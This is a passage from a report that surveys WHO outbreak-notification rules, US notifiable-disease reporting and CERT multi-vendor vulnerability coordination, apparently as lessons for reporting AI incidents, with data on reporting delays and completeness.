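WHO can act without waiting for a state to report an outbreak, using news stories, messages from doctors, reports from other governments and other unofficial sources. Before acting on such a report, it must ask the state where the event is supposedly happening to verify it. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and send the information it already has. WHO may hide a source's identity only where it can justify doing so.

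If the report looks serious, WHO must offer to help investigate. The state can refuse, but if the risk is great enough, WHO should then share what it knows with other states, after taking the refusing state's views into account. A government that tries to hide an outbreak therefore risks losing control over how others learn about it.

Information from the state itself has more protection. WHO generally keeps notifications and consultations from other states until one of several conditions applies:

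- WHO has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of people or goods calls for immediate international controls.

WHO must consult the state before passing the information on. It may then also tell the public, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need a reliable account. These rules separate a private warning to the coordinator, a confidential warning to others at risk, and public disclosure, all of which the companies in the Hugging Face case had to improvise.

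### When WHO declares an emergency

WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern if an event is extraordinary, puts other states at risk through international spread and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state and seeks advice from an Emergency Committee of experts, who should include at least one nominee of that state. If the state disagrees that there is an emergency, the matter goes to the committee after at most 48 hours of talks. The state can present its case to the committee but cannot demand a postponement, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

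A declaration allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as testing, isolation and travel. These are non-binding and expire after three months unless WHO renews them. In late November 2026, for example, WHO updated its recommendations on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after the committee met (WHO, 2026).

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency, which applies only to communicable diseases that meet four further conditions. The event must be spreading widely in multiple states, exceeding health systems' capacity, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring rapid, coordinated action across whole governments and societies. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough, so WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

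States rejected another proposal, an "early action alert" for events that call for WHO's advice but fall short of an emergency. States can still privately consult and notify WHO at that stage, but WHO has no formal public warning short of declaring a full emergency. States instead added a level at the top of the scale, where governments are already likely to be paying attention.

A declaration is a late signal because by the time an event meets the definition of an international emergency, the earlier chances to contain it have usually passed. WHO declared mpox an international emergency twice within two years (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*).

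### How fast the warnings travel

In 2021 Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed a way to measure those earlier stages, called 7-1-7. The target is for a country to detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible public health authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. The actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and setting up coordination. WHO has since adopted the target in its programme of work, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand.

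*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

| Stage | Target | Median | Range | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 0–157 days | 22 (54%) |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 0–24 days | 29 (71%) |
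| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 0–72 days | 20 (49%) |
| All three | | | | 11 (27%) |

Notification was the fastest of the three stages. Half of the events reached the authorities on the day someone first recorded them. Notification was most often delayed in district, state and other offices between the clinic and the national government. One event went undetected for 157 days. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease.

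The countries chose events to represent the risks they face and needed usable records for each, so the percentages may not hold for outbreaks in general. Poorly recorded outbreaks are probably handled more slowly. The notification figure covers only reports to a domestic health authority, not the step from the national government to WHO, where diplomacy and economics matter more.

Two surveys asked focal points about that last step. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports responses from 133 focal points in 2009 and 2010. Although 89% called the 24-hour limit reasonable, 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) covers 121 focal points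 surveyed in late 2019, just before COVID-19. The Regulations had been in force for 12 years by then, yet 28% said they usually took 48 to 72 hours to report an event after deciding it was notifiable. More than a third needed clearance from other ministries or agencies, and 41% said that a lack of authority affected how promptly they reported.

These are officials' own accounts, so they may understate the delays. They also begin after someone has decided that an event is notifiable, and a reluctant government can put off that decision.

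### Ebola and COVID-19

The West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, began in Guinea in December 2013. Doctors mistook it for other diseases for months, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014, after a laboratory had identified the virus. The Director-General declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement.

Under Annex 2 this was an easy case, since Ebola is deadly and Guinea had never recorded an outbreak of it. The notification rule could do little in the first three months because nobody knew what to report. Guinea then reported the outbreak as required, but a prompt declaration and an adequate response did not follow. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials worried in June 2014 about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. Fear of economic harm can therefore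 slow the coordinator as well as the reporting state.

COVID-19 tested WHO's use of unofficial reports. Doctors in Wuhan told local health officials about unexplained pneumonia cases in the last days of December 2019. On 31 December WHO's office in China found a notice about the cases on the city health commission's website. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, about a day later than the Regulations allow.

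WHO's own monitoring picked up this outbreak quickly. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether it was an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when 18 other countries had cases. An independent panel that reviewed the response concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier. It also found that many governments waited for weeks after the declaration before taking strong measures.

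The committee disagreed partly because WHO had only one public level of alert. Some members accepted that the outbreak was dangerous but thought it was too early for WHO's highest warning. An early action alert would have given them another option, though governments might have ignored it too.

### Omicron and the price of reporting

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later called Omicron, only 15 days after the earliest confirmed sample was collected. The next day the United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The United States, the European Union and many others soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's government said the world was punishing it for having good laboratories.

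The restrictions depended more on which country had reported Omicron than on where the variant was present. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it was already in Europe before South Africa reported it.

A rough calculation shows why this might discourage the next country. Suppose that news of an outbreak will cost a country $100 million in lost trade and tourism. If the country reports, it receives help worth $10 million, for a net cost of $90 million. If it stays silent and others find out anyway, it loses the $100 million plus another $20 million from damaged trust. With *p* as the chance that others find out,

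expected cost of silence = *p* × $120 million.

Reporting leads to smaller losses only if *p* is above 75%. This calculation leaves out the harm an uncontrolled outbreak does at home, which is a strong reason to ask for help early. It also leaves out the benefit to other countries, because a government that looks only at its own losses would ignore that benefit.

The Regulations act on each part of this calculation. Unofficial reports and reports from other states raise *p*, and offers of assistance raise the value of the help. Limits on travel and trade measures are supposed to reduce the losses. If the losses fell to $50 million, reporting would leave a state better off once *p* exceeded 57%.

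Article 43 sets those limits. A state may go beyond WHO's recommendations, but its measures must be based on scientific principles and evidence and be no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives. If it refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must generally give WHO its reasons within 48 hours of acting. It must review the measure within three months. WHO can ask it to reconsider, and an affected state can request talks. Under the 2024 amendments, the Director-General may help arrange those talks.

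None of this would have helped South Africa much. The United Kingdom lifted its restrictions after 19 days and the United States after 32, long before a three-month review would have been due. South Africa had already suffered the losses by then, and the Regulations provide no penalty for excessive measures and no compensation for the country that reported. WHO publicly advised against blanket travel bans at the time, in part because they discourage reporting, but governments were free to disregard the advice.

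There is reasonable evidence that officials worry about such losses. In the survey by Packer and colleagues, 33% of focal points said possible damage to trade or tourism affected how promptly they notified WHO, and 40% said the same of their country's image. Another concern, shared by 53%, was what WHO would do with the information, such as passing it to other countries. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify a potential emergency, though officials have little incentive to admit this, even anonymously. One of those who did admit it gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

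The earlier survey, by Anema and colleagues, found less concern about communicating early with WHO. In it, 18% of focal points feared unnecessary travel or trade restrictions, and 42% had none of the listed concerns. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so they don't show that fear has grown. South Africa reported Omicron despite the risk, and no study cited here examines whether states became more reluctant to report afterwards. Losses from reporting do give states a reason not to report, but how many reports they have prevented is unknown. Slow clearance and unrecognised cases are better documented causes of delay.

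### The Regulations at the end of 2026

The 2024 amendments came into force on 19 September 2025 for most states, with a date one year later for states that had rejected an earlier set of procedural amendments. A state can accept amendments with a reservation, which stands unless at least a third of the other states concerned object and the reservation is then found incompatible with the Regulations' purpose.

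Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections after approval. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States had political objections, mainly about sovereignty. States that reject an amendment remain bound by the older text, including the 24-hour duty to notify, which dates from 2005. However, it is unclear what a declaration of a pandemic emergency would mean for a state that never accepted the term.

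A new committee of states that oversees how countries carry out the Regulations first met from 31 August to 2 September 2026. It is meant to help states cooperate and learn from one another, and it cannot punish violations. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger compliance body. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) object in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee* that the committee's draft terms would weaken states' oversight of WHO itself.

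Funding is the other unsettled issue. Poorer countries are expected to build expensive surveillance systems whose warnings benefit everyone. The amendments set up a mechanism to coordinate funding, but no new fund. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, criticises the amendments for placing no concrete duty on richer states to provide money, technology or timely access to medicines. The help a country can expect when weighing whether to report an outbreak therefore remains uncertain.

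The United States has moved furthest from the system, although its own proposals in 2022 began the latest round of amendments. It formally rejected the resulting amendments on 18 July 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025). Its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. The Regulations allow countries outside WHO to take part, but they have no article on members that leave. The United States may still be bound by the 2005 version, which it accepted with a reservation about the powers of its individual states. A lawyer could also argue that its obligations ended with its membership. Either way, WHO now has less influence over whether the United States, which has one of the world's largest disease-surveillance systems, warns it of an outbreak.

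## How national notifiable-disease systems find outbreaks

WHO can pass on only what countries find within their borders, and most outbreaks first appear as ordinary-looking cases in separate clinics. To link these cases, countries require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases, known as notifiable diseases, to a public health authority. Researchers have studied these systems for decades and have good evidence on how often people comply with a duty to report small events that may be part of something larger.

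### From a clinic to the national agency

Suppose a woman in California sees her doctor about fever and diarrhoea, and a laboratory finds *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, in her sample. California's rules give the doctor one working day to tell the health officer for the area where the patient lives (reprinted with proposed amendments in California Department of Public Health, *Reportable Disease Changes*, 2024). The laboratory reports the positive test separately. The local health department checks that she is getting treatment, asks what she has eaten and looks for other people with the same illness. It also sends the case to the state, which forwards a version without her name to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

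According to CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance*, state law requires doctors, hospitals and laboratories to report cases to health departments, but health departments notify CDC voluntarily. Each state chooses its own list of reportable diseases. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, an association of public health officials, decides each year which of those diseases states should also notify CDC about.

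All 50 states take part anyway, as do New York City, Washington DC and eight territories and associated countries, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). They have good reasons to cooperate, since CDC gives them money, software and help with outbreaks, and they do not compete with one another for customers. Voluntary sharing may work less well among AI providers because they do compete.

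How fast a report must travel depends on the disease:

| Step | *Salmonella* infection | Measles |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor to local health officer | Within one working day | Immediately, by telephone |
| Local health officer to state | At least weekly | Immediately, by telephone |
| State to CDC | In the next reporting cycle | By telephone within 24 hours, once confirmed |

For the last step, CDC (2026) also has a faster tier for emergencies such as smallpox, with notice by telephone within four hours. The deadline can depend as much on the circumstances as on the disease. A case of anthrax calls for notice within 24 hours if it has a natural or occupational source and responds to treatment, but within four hours if nobody can identify the source. A single case of brucellosis, an infection that people usually catch from livestock, can wait for the next cycle, but several cases close together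 in time or place call for earlier notice.

California's reporting duty, like the one in the International Health Regulations, extends beyond listed diseases. Doctors must immediately report any unusual disease and any outbreak by telephone. An outbreak means more cases than usual for the place and time, so a single case of a long-absent disease may count as one. Failing to report is a misdemeanor, according to Kern County Public Health's *Communicable Disease Reporting* (2022).

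### How certain a case has to be

A case definition lists the evidence that officials need before they count a patient as a case. The evidence can be clinical (symptoms), laboratory (test results) or epidemiological (such as contact with a known case). Officials then class the case as suspected ("possible" in EU law), probable or confirmed.

Case definitions vary by disease. For measles, a child with a fever and a rash might be a suspected case. The case becomes probable if the symptoms fit the full description but there is no useful test result, and confirmed after a positive test or known contact with a confirmed case.

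Without common definitions, a county that counted suspected cases would seem to have more measles than a neighbour that counted only confirmed ones. But confirmation takes time, so the US system requires different levels of certainty at different steps. California doctors must report measles on suspicion, while CDC asks states to report only confirmed cases, within 24 hours of confirmation. If the test takes four days, CDC may hear about a case four days after the local health department, which can start work in the meantime. For a few diseases, including plague, botulism and SARS, CDC asks states to report cases before anyone has classified them.

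### Why doctors and laboratories both report

One report per patient would be enough if every report arrived and contained everything the health department needed. In *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting*, Dixon, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how far real reports fall short of this, using 13,269 reports of seven diseases that doctors and laboratories sent to the Indianapolis health department between 2010 and 2012.

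| | Doctors, clinics and hospitals | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known cases reported | 19.1% | 84.4% |
| Average delay after the test | 10.5 days | 2.2 days |
| Median delay | 5 days | 1 day |
| Patient's street address included | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Patient's ethnicity included | 56.4% | 0.0% |
| Test performed included | 68.8% | 99.9% |

Laboratories reported faster and missed far fewer cases, partly because they sent most reports electronically. Doctors more often supplied the details that investigators need to find and interview a patient. Only a doctor can report a patient who is never tested. Doctors' reporting rates ranged from 44% for chlamydia to 0.5% for hepatitis B, perhaps because they saw many hepatitis cases as long-standing, low-priority infections.

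The dual duty creates duplicates. The 13,269 reports described only 9,034 cases, and the health department had no common patient number for matching the reports. Dixon and colleagues linked them using names, birth dates and telephone numbers, with a little human checking. Duplicates are therefore manageable if each report contains enough information to identify the event. For AI agents, the shared identities that Reid and colleagues propose could be used to match reports.

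### How many cases go unreported

The Indianapolis percentages cover only cases that the health department knew about. Many others are never recorded because some infected people have no symptoms, others don't see a doctor, and doctors may misdiagnose the disease or forget to report it. Only about one dengue infection in five causes symptoms, according to *Estimating the prevalence of infectious diseases from under-reported age-dependent compulsorily notification databases*.

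Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues (2011), in *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006*, identified patients whose billing codes indicated a reportable disease at eight large health systems, then checked whether the state had received a report for each one. For 49 of 53 diseases, the state had received reports for fewer than half of the patients.

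| Disease | Estimated share reported, 2000–2006 |
|---|---|
| *Salmonella* infection | 44.8% |
| Meningococcal disease | 21.2% |
| Whooping cough | 20.3% |
| Tuberculosis | 7.1% |
| Toxic shock syndrome | 3.2% |

Billing codes exaggerate the gap, because hospitals sometimes enter the wrong code. The codes included nine cases of smallpox, a disease eradicated decades earlier. In a separate check of medical records, only 29% of tuberculosis codes were correct. At that rate, the 1,439 patients with a tuberculosis code would include about 417 real cases, and the 100 reports would cover 24% of them instead of 7%, which is still poor for an airborne disease.

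North Carolina doctors had a legal duty to report throughout the study. Reporting rose after the state extended the duty to laboratories in 1998, but it stayed low overall. Diseases that a laboratory test can confirm had the highest reporting rates. Toxic shock syndrome, which a doctor has to recognise from a combination of symptoms, had a much lower rate. This is a reason to prefer simple reporting thresholds that someone can check quickly, even if they match the danger less exactly.

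### Automatic reports from laboratories

Software can recognise a positive test and report it without anyone filling in a form. Panackal, Tsui and colleagues (2002), in *Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases*, tested such a program on results from eight hospital laboratories around Pittsburgh in 2000. Staff kept mailing or faxing their usual reports and did not know about the program.

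The program produced its alerts a median of one day after the result, compared with five days for paper reports. It caught an estimated 74% of cases and paper reports caught 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The program was not yet connected to the health department, so the four-day gain is hypothetical.

Most of the program's mistakes came from free text. It looked for codes, and in 22 of the 25 cases it missed, a technician had typed the bacterium's name instead. It also produced ten false reports. When technicians entered "no" followed by the code for *Salmonella*, the program recorded a positive case. In another patient's record, it mistook "LIST" in a delivery address for the code for *Listeria*. One hospital's habits accounted for most of the missed cases, so the program performed much worse there than its average would suggest.

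Automated reporting has captured many cases that people did not report. In Kansas City in 2002, 144 reports arrived by both electronic and conventional routes, and another 213 arrived only electronically, according to *Multijurisdictional Approach to Biosurveillance, Kansas City*. But M’ikanatha, Southwell and Lautenbach (2003), in *Automated Laboratory Reporting of Infectious Diseases in a Climate of Bioterrorism*, reviewed five electronic systems and found problems with transmission and accuracy. They recommend a backup route and a continuing role for human judgement. Without these safeguards, health departments can mistake a failed connection for an absence of cases.

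### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Comparing two incomplete lists of cases gives a rough estimate of how many cases are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches a batch of fish, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch are marked, the first batch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

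Panackal and colleagues did the same with their two lists. After they removed the ten false reports, the electronic list had 106 cases and the paper list had 94, with 69 cases on both. The program had therefore found 69 of the 94 paper cases, or 73%. If it found the same share of all cases, its 106 cases are 73% of the total:

estimated total = (electronic list × paper list) ÷ cases on both = (106 × 94) ÷ 69 ≈ 144.

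The lists together contain 106 + 94 − 69 = 131 different cases, so about 13 were on neither.

The estimate is sensitive to errors in the lists. If the researchers had left in the ten false reports, the electronic list would have had 116 cases and the estimated total would have risen to 158. Failing to match two reports about the same patient also raises the estimate, because it reduces the overlap between the lists.

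The method also assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is often false because severe cases are more likely to be on both lists. If there are 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones, and each list includes 90% of the severe cases and 30% of the mild ones, then each list has 120 cases and the two share 81 + 9 = 90. The formula gives (120 × 120) ÷ 90 = 160 cases instead of the actual 200. Comparing laboratory lists also cannot find people who were never tested, so the 144 in Pittsburgh were only the cases that laboratories could have reported.

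### Reports in time to warn people

Health departments use contact tracing to warn people whom a patient may have infected. Staff ask the patient where they have been and whom they have met, then call those people and offer advice, testing or treatment, usually without naming the patient. This makes a specific organisation responsible for warning the people at risk. In the Hugging Face case, no outside body was responsible for finding the holders of the accounts that OpenAI's agents had used.

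There is little time to protect people exposed to measles. A vaccine can still work within about three days of exposure, and an injection of antibodies can help for about six. Patients become infectious around four days before their rash appears, so even if a doctor recognises measles on the first day of the rash, the earliest contacts are already too late for the vaccine and have about two days left for the antibodies. A report that took five days, the median for doctors in Indianapolis, would miss that deadline by about three days. That median comes from less urgent diseases, though, and doctors presumably report measles faster.

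*Timeliness of notification systems for infectious diseases* (Swaan, van den Broek and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 48 studies of reporting speed in 17 countries. Of the 39 studies with a set deadline, only 11 (28%) found that at least 80% of reports arrived on time. Electronic systems were faster in 10 of 13 comparisons, but few were fast enough to meet their deadlines.

The review also used stricter time limits, measured from a patient's first symptoms and short enough for officials to stop further infections. None of the studies found reporting that met these limits. A faster reporting form can do little to shorten the delay when a patient waits four days to see a doctor or a test takes three days.

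### Finding an outbreak in weekly counts

Each report describes one patient, and someone still has to notice that there are too many of them. A simple statistical alarm compares this week's count with the counts for similar weeks in earlier years. It sounds if

this week's count > average + *k* × standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much the earlier counts vary, and *k* sets how unusual a count has to be to be flagged. A *k* of 2 is a common choice.

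Suppose a county's weekly counts of *Salmonella* infections for the same three weeks in each of the past three years were 3, 6, 5, 9, 4, 7, 2, 5 and 4. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.1. With *k* = 2, the limit is 5 + 2 × 2.1 = 9.2, so ten cases set off the alarm. With *k* = 3, the limit is about 11.4, so twelve cases are needed.

The stricter limit reduces false alarms but misses more outbreaks. The table assumes that cases occur independently at an average of five a week, and that an outbreak adds six more on average.

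| | *k* = 2 (ten cases) | *k* = 3 (twelve cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | 3.2% | 0.55% |
| False alarms a year for one disease | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms a year for 60 such diseases | 99 | 17 |
| Chance of detecting the outbreak in its first week | 66% | 42% |

A county that watched 60 diseases at *k* = 2 would investigate about two false alarms a week. Staff can manage that if checking an alarm takes a few telephone calls, but they will soon start to ignore the alarms if each one requires a laboratory investigation.

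Past outbreaks can also make the limit too high. If an outbreak had raised the week with nine cases to 20, the limit at *k* = 2 would rise to almost 17, and a new outbreak would have to be much larger to exceed it. Health agencies therefore use versions of the method that give less weight to unusually high past weeks.

A change in reporting can also look like an outbreak. If Pittsburgh's health department had simply added the electronic cases to the paper ones, its count would have risen from 94 to 131, a 39% increase with no additional illness. Steady under-reporting is less of a problem because it lowers both the normal count and the new one, though it makes small outbreaks harder to detect.

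### Matching bacteria with PulseNet

Case counts work poorly when an outbreak is spread thinly over a large area. If a contaminated food causes three infections in each of ten states, and each state normally has about 50 *Salmonella* cases a week, no state will notice the difference between 50 and 53. But if all 30 patients have nearly identical bacteria, they probably have a common source.

PulseNet, a US network of public health laboratories, looks for such matches. CDC and state laboratories started it in 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants made more than 700 people ill in four states and killed four children. A state laboratory reads the genetic code of the bacteria from each patient and uploads it to a shared database. When several patients' bacteria match closely, investigators ask what those people ate and test suspected foods for the same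 strain.

In *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet* (2016), Scharff and colleagues estimated that the network prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year through better information and greater pressure on food companies, and nearly 20,000 more through faster recalls. They estimated that it saves $544 million a year and costs public health agencies $7.3 million.

States joined PulseNet at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in reported illness between states. The estimate for recalls rests on a fairly direct mechanism. The much larger figure is less certain because it assumes that companies became more careful once investigators could trace outbreaks to them, and food safety rules were also changing in those years. Even if the true benefit were a tenth of the estimate, it would exceed the cost several times over.

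The method is slow, usually taking three to four weeks from the start of an illness to connect a patient to an outbreak. It also needs living bacteria, and many hospitals now use rapid tests that identify an infection without growing any. These tests help the patient sooner but leave nothing to fingerprint unless the laboratory also grows bacteria from a sample. A match can also mislead if the strain is so common that unrelated patients carry it.

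### The EU's 24-hour alert

An outbreak that crosses a border inside the European Union sets off a stronger duty than one that crosses a US state line. National authorities must post an alert on the Early Warning and Response System, a confidential online platform that connects them with the European Commission and the EU's disease control agency, ECDC. The European Union's Regulation 2022/2371 requires an alert when a threat meets all three of these conditions:

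- It is unusual for the place and time, may cause significant illness or death, may grow rapidly, or may exceed a country's capacity to respond. Any one of these is enough.
- It affects or may affect more than one member state.
- It requires or may require a coordinated response at EU level.

The word "may" allows an alert before damage occurs. The threat does not have to be on a list of diseases, and the system also covers chemical and environmental dangers and threats of unknown origin.

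The 24-hour deadline comes from an older measure, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/253* (2017), and runs from when a country or the Commission first becomes aware of the threat. Missing information does not justify a delay, but the alert must explain how the threat meets the conditions. Other countries can then add comments, and the country that raised the alert can close it only after all the countries concerned agree. The European Commission's *Surveillance and early warning* still gives a 24-hour limit, although the Commission plans to update the 2017 procedures.

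The US chain collects individual cases, most of them unimportant on their own, so that someone can find a pattern. The EU alert instead starts after a national authority has recognised a threat, and it reaches the other governments without a coordinator first having to work out whom to warn. The EU collects individual cases through a separate surveillance network, which covers about 50 diseases and health issues.

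A deadline that starts when officials become aware of a threat still requires them to judge when an event has become one. The European Commission posted the first alert about COVID-19 on 9 January 2020, nine days after WHO's office in China had found the notice from Wuhan. It was unclear then whether the illness passed easily between people, so an official could reasonably have doubted that it threatened several European countries.

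### Privacy and the cost of reporting

Disease reports contain information that patients might want kept private. California doctors must include the patient's name, address, Social Security number, occupation and sexual orientation if they know them. The local health officer can disclose this information only if the law permits it or the patient agrees in writing. The local health department needs the name to find the patient and trace contacts, but the CDC can look for patterns without it.

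The Federal Register notice acknowledges that a record without names could still identify someone through the combination of birth date, diagnosis date and county of residence. The EU allows countries to exchange names and health data for contact tracing across borders, but only among the countries involved. The platform deletes the messages within 14 days.

The notice also estimates that health departments spend about 18,354 hours a year on sending cases to CDC, roughly the working time of nine full-time employees. Nearly two thirds of those hours go into modernising their computer systems. A state's weekly transmission takes about 20 minutes if it is automated and two hours if staff prepare it by hand. About 90% of notifications are now sent automatically. The estimate excludes the time that doctors and laboratories spend on the original reports and the time spent on the local investigations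 that follow.

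## How CERTs coordinate vulnerabilities that affect many vendors

Computer security also got its first coordinator because of an outbreak. On the evening of 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying worm. Within 24 hours it had hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *The Morris Worm*. A friend of Morris's anonymously sent out instructions for stopping it, but few people received them in time because the worm had clogged the network.

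DARPA, the US military research agency that had funded the early internet, expected similar attacks to follow. Twelve days later, its deputy director and the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh, as Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) recounts. They named it the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), and it is now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Many countries and companies have similar teams, often called CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams).

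CERT/CC is best known for coordinating vulnerabilities, weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit. Unlike a doctor reporting a disease, a researcher can report a vulnerability before it harms anyone, which gives the vendor (the company or project that makes the product) time to write a patch. But anyone who reads the report may learn how to attack the product, a danger that a measles report doesn't pose. Much of the practice therefore concerns who hears about a flaw before the patch is ready.

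### From a private report to joint publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free program that opens image files, and 40 companies have built the program into phones, cameras and hospital scanners. If the researcher tells only the program's author, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the author's fixed version with the old one. The 40 companies would then have to repair their products while attackers may already be using the flaw.

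The researcher can ask CERT/CC to handle the case instead. CERT/CC tries to confirm the flaw, decides whether to accept the case and then contacts the vendors, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

Finding every affected vendor is often the hardest part of coordination. Vendors don't always know which components their products contain, and two vendors may list the same component under different names. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, helps where one exists. But at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which assigns ID numbers to vulnerabilities, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers still make it hard to connect a flaw to the products it affects.

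A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number lets everyone confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. The Indianapolis health department had no equivalent for matching its duplicate reports. Vendors, researchers and national response teams can all become numbering authorities, and the one whose scope best fits the flaw, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), each authority chooses its own disclosure policy, so a CVE number doesn't determine who should be told about the flaw or when.

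CERT/CC typically shares its draft notice and the CVE number with the vendor and the reporter one to two weeks before publication. They publish together on the agreed day so that one vendor's announcement does not expose another vendor's customers.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication after 45 days by default, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the remedy requires changing an established standard. It can't force a vendor to write a patch, so its main leverage is the prospect of publication. The reporter can publish at any time.

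When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day deadline in 2000, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", Government Technology reported. He also conceded that CERT/CC could hardly please both those who wanted faster publication and those who wanted vendors to have more time.

### Keeping a secret among many companies

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw private until a set date. Each company that joins can protect its own customers, but it is also one more place from which the news can leak. If each of *n* companies independently has a chance *p* of leaking, then

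chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each company independently has a 1% chance of leaking the vulnerability, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten companies, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. Whoever runs the embargo therefore has a reason to leave out some affected companies, most likely small ones.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, has written guidance on coordinating vulnerabilities that affect many vendors. Its older advice mainly concerned one finder and one vendor, but Art Manion of CERT/CC told PortSwigger, a security company, that practice had to change as software supply chains grew longer. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016), a draft, worked through cases ranging from a flaw with no affected users to one that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about it.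 The later version, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), advises companies to build relationships in advance, use a coordinator where appropriate and respond quickly if a vulnerability becomes public early.

FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass a message on. These are the labels in the 2022 version:

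| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

For example, if a coordinator sent an AMBER warning to the firm that supplies a booking agent, the firm could alert the hotels that use the agent. The labels have no legal force of their own, so a company that ignores them mainly risks being left out of future warnings.

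### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2017, several research teams independently discovered that most modern processors could leak private data. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory, and a malicious program can recover passwords or other data by timing how quickly that memory responds. One flaw, Meltdown, mainly affected Intel chips and exposed the operating system's memory. The other, Spectre, affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm and caused other programs to leak their own data. Both were especially serious for cloud companies, which run many customers' programs on one machine.

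Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told the three chip designers about the two flaws on 1 June 2017. Its usual 90 days before disclosure would have ended on 30 August. But the fixes required changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services, so the companies agreed to delay disclosure until 9 January 2018, 222 days after the report. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) still cites the two flaws as examples of the team's rare exceptions.

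| Party | When it learned |
|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 |
| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the main Linux companies | Later in 2017, under embargo |
| Lenovo and Alibaba, as customers of Intel | Before the US government, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| FreeBSD, a free operating system | Late December 2017 |
| OpenBSD, another free operating system, and many smaller cloud companies | From the public news in January 2018 |
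| CERT/CC and the US government | From the public news in January 2018 |

The embargo broke partly because Linux developers work in public. Outsiders noticed the developers rushing through an unusually large change to the core of the system. On 26 December, an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips didn't need the change, which gave a strong hint about the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel's processors had a serious design flaw. By the next day an outside researcher had built a working attack from the public clues, and the companies published six days early.

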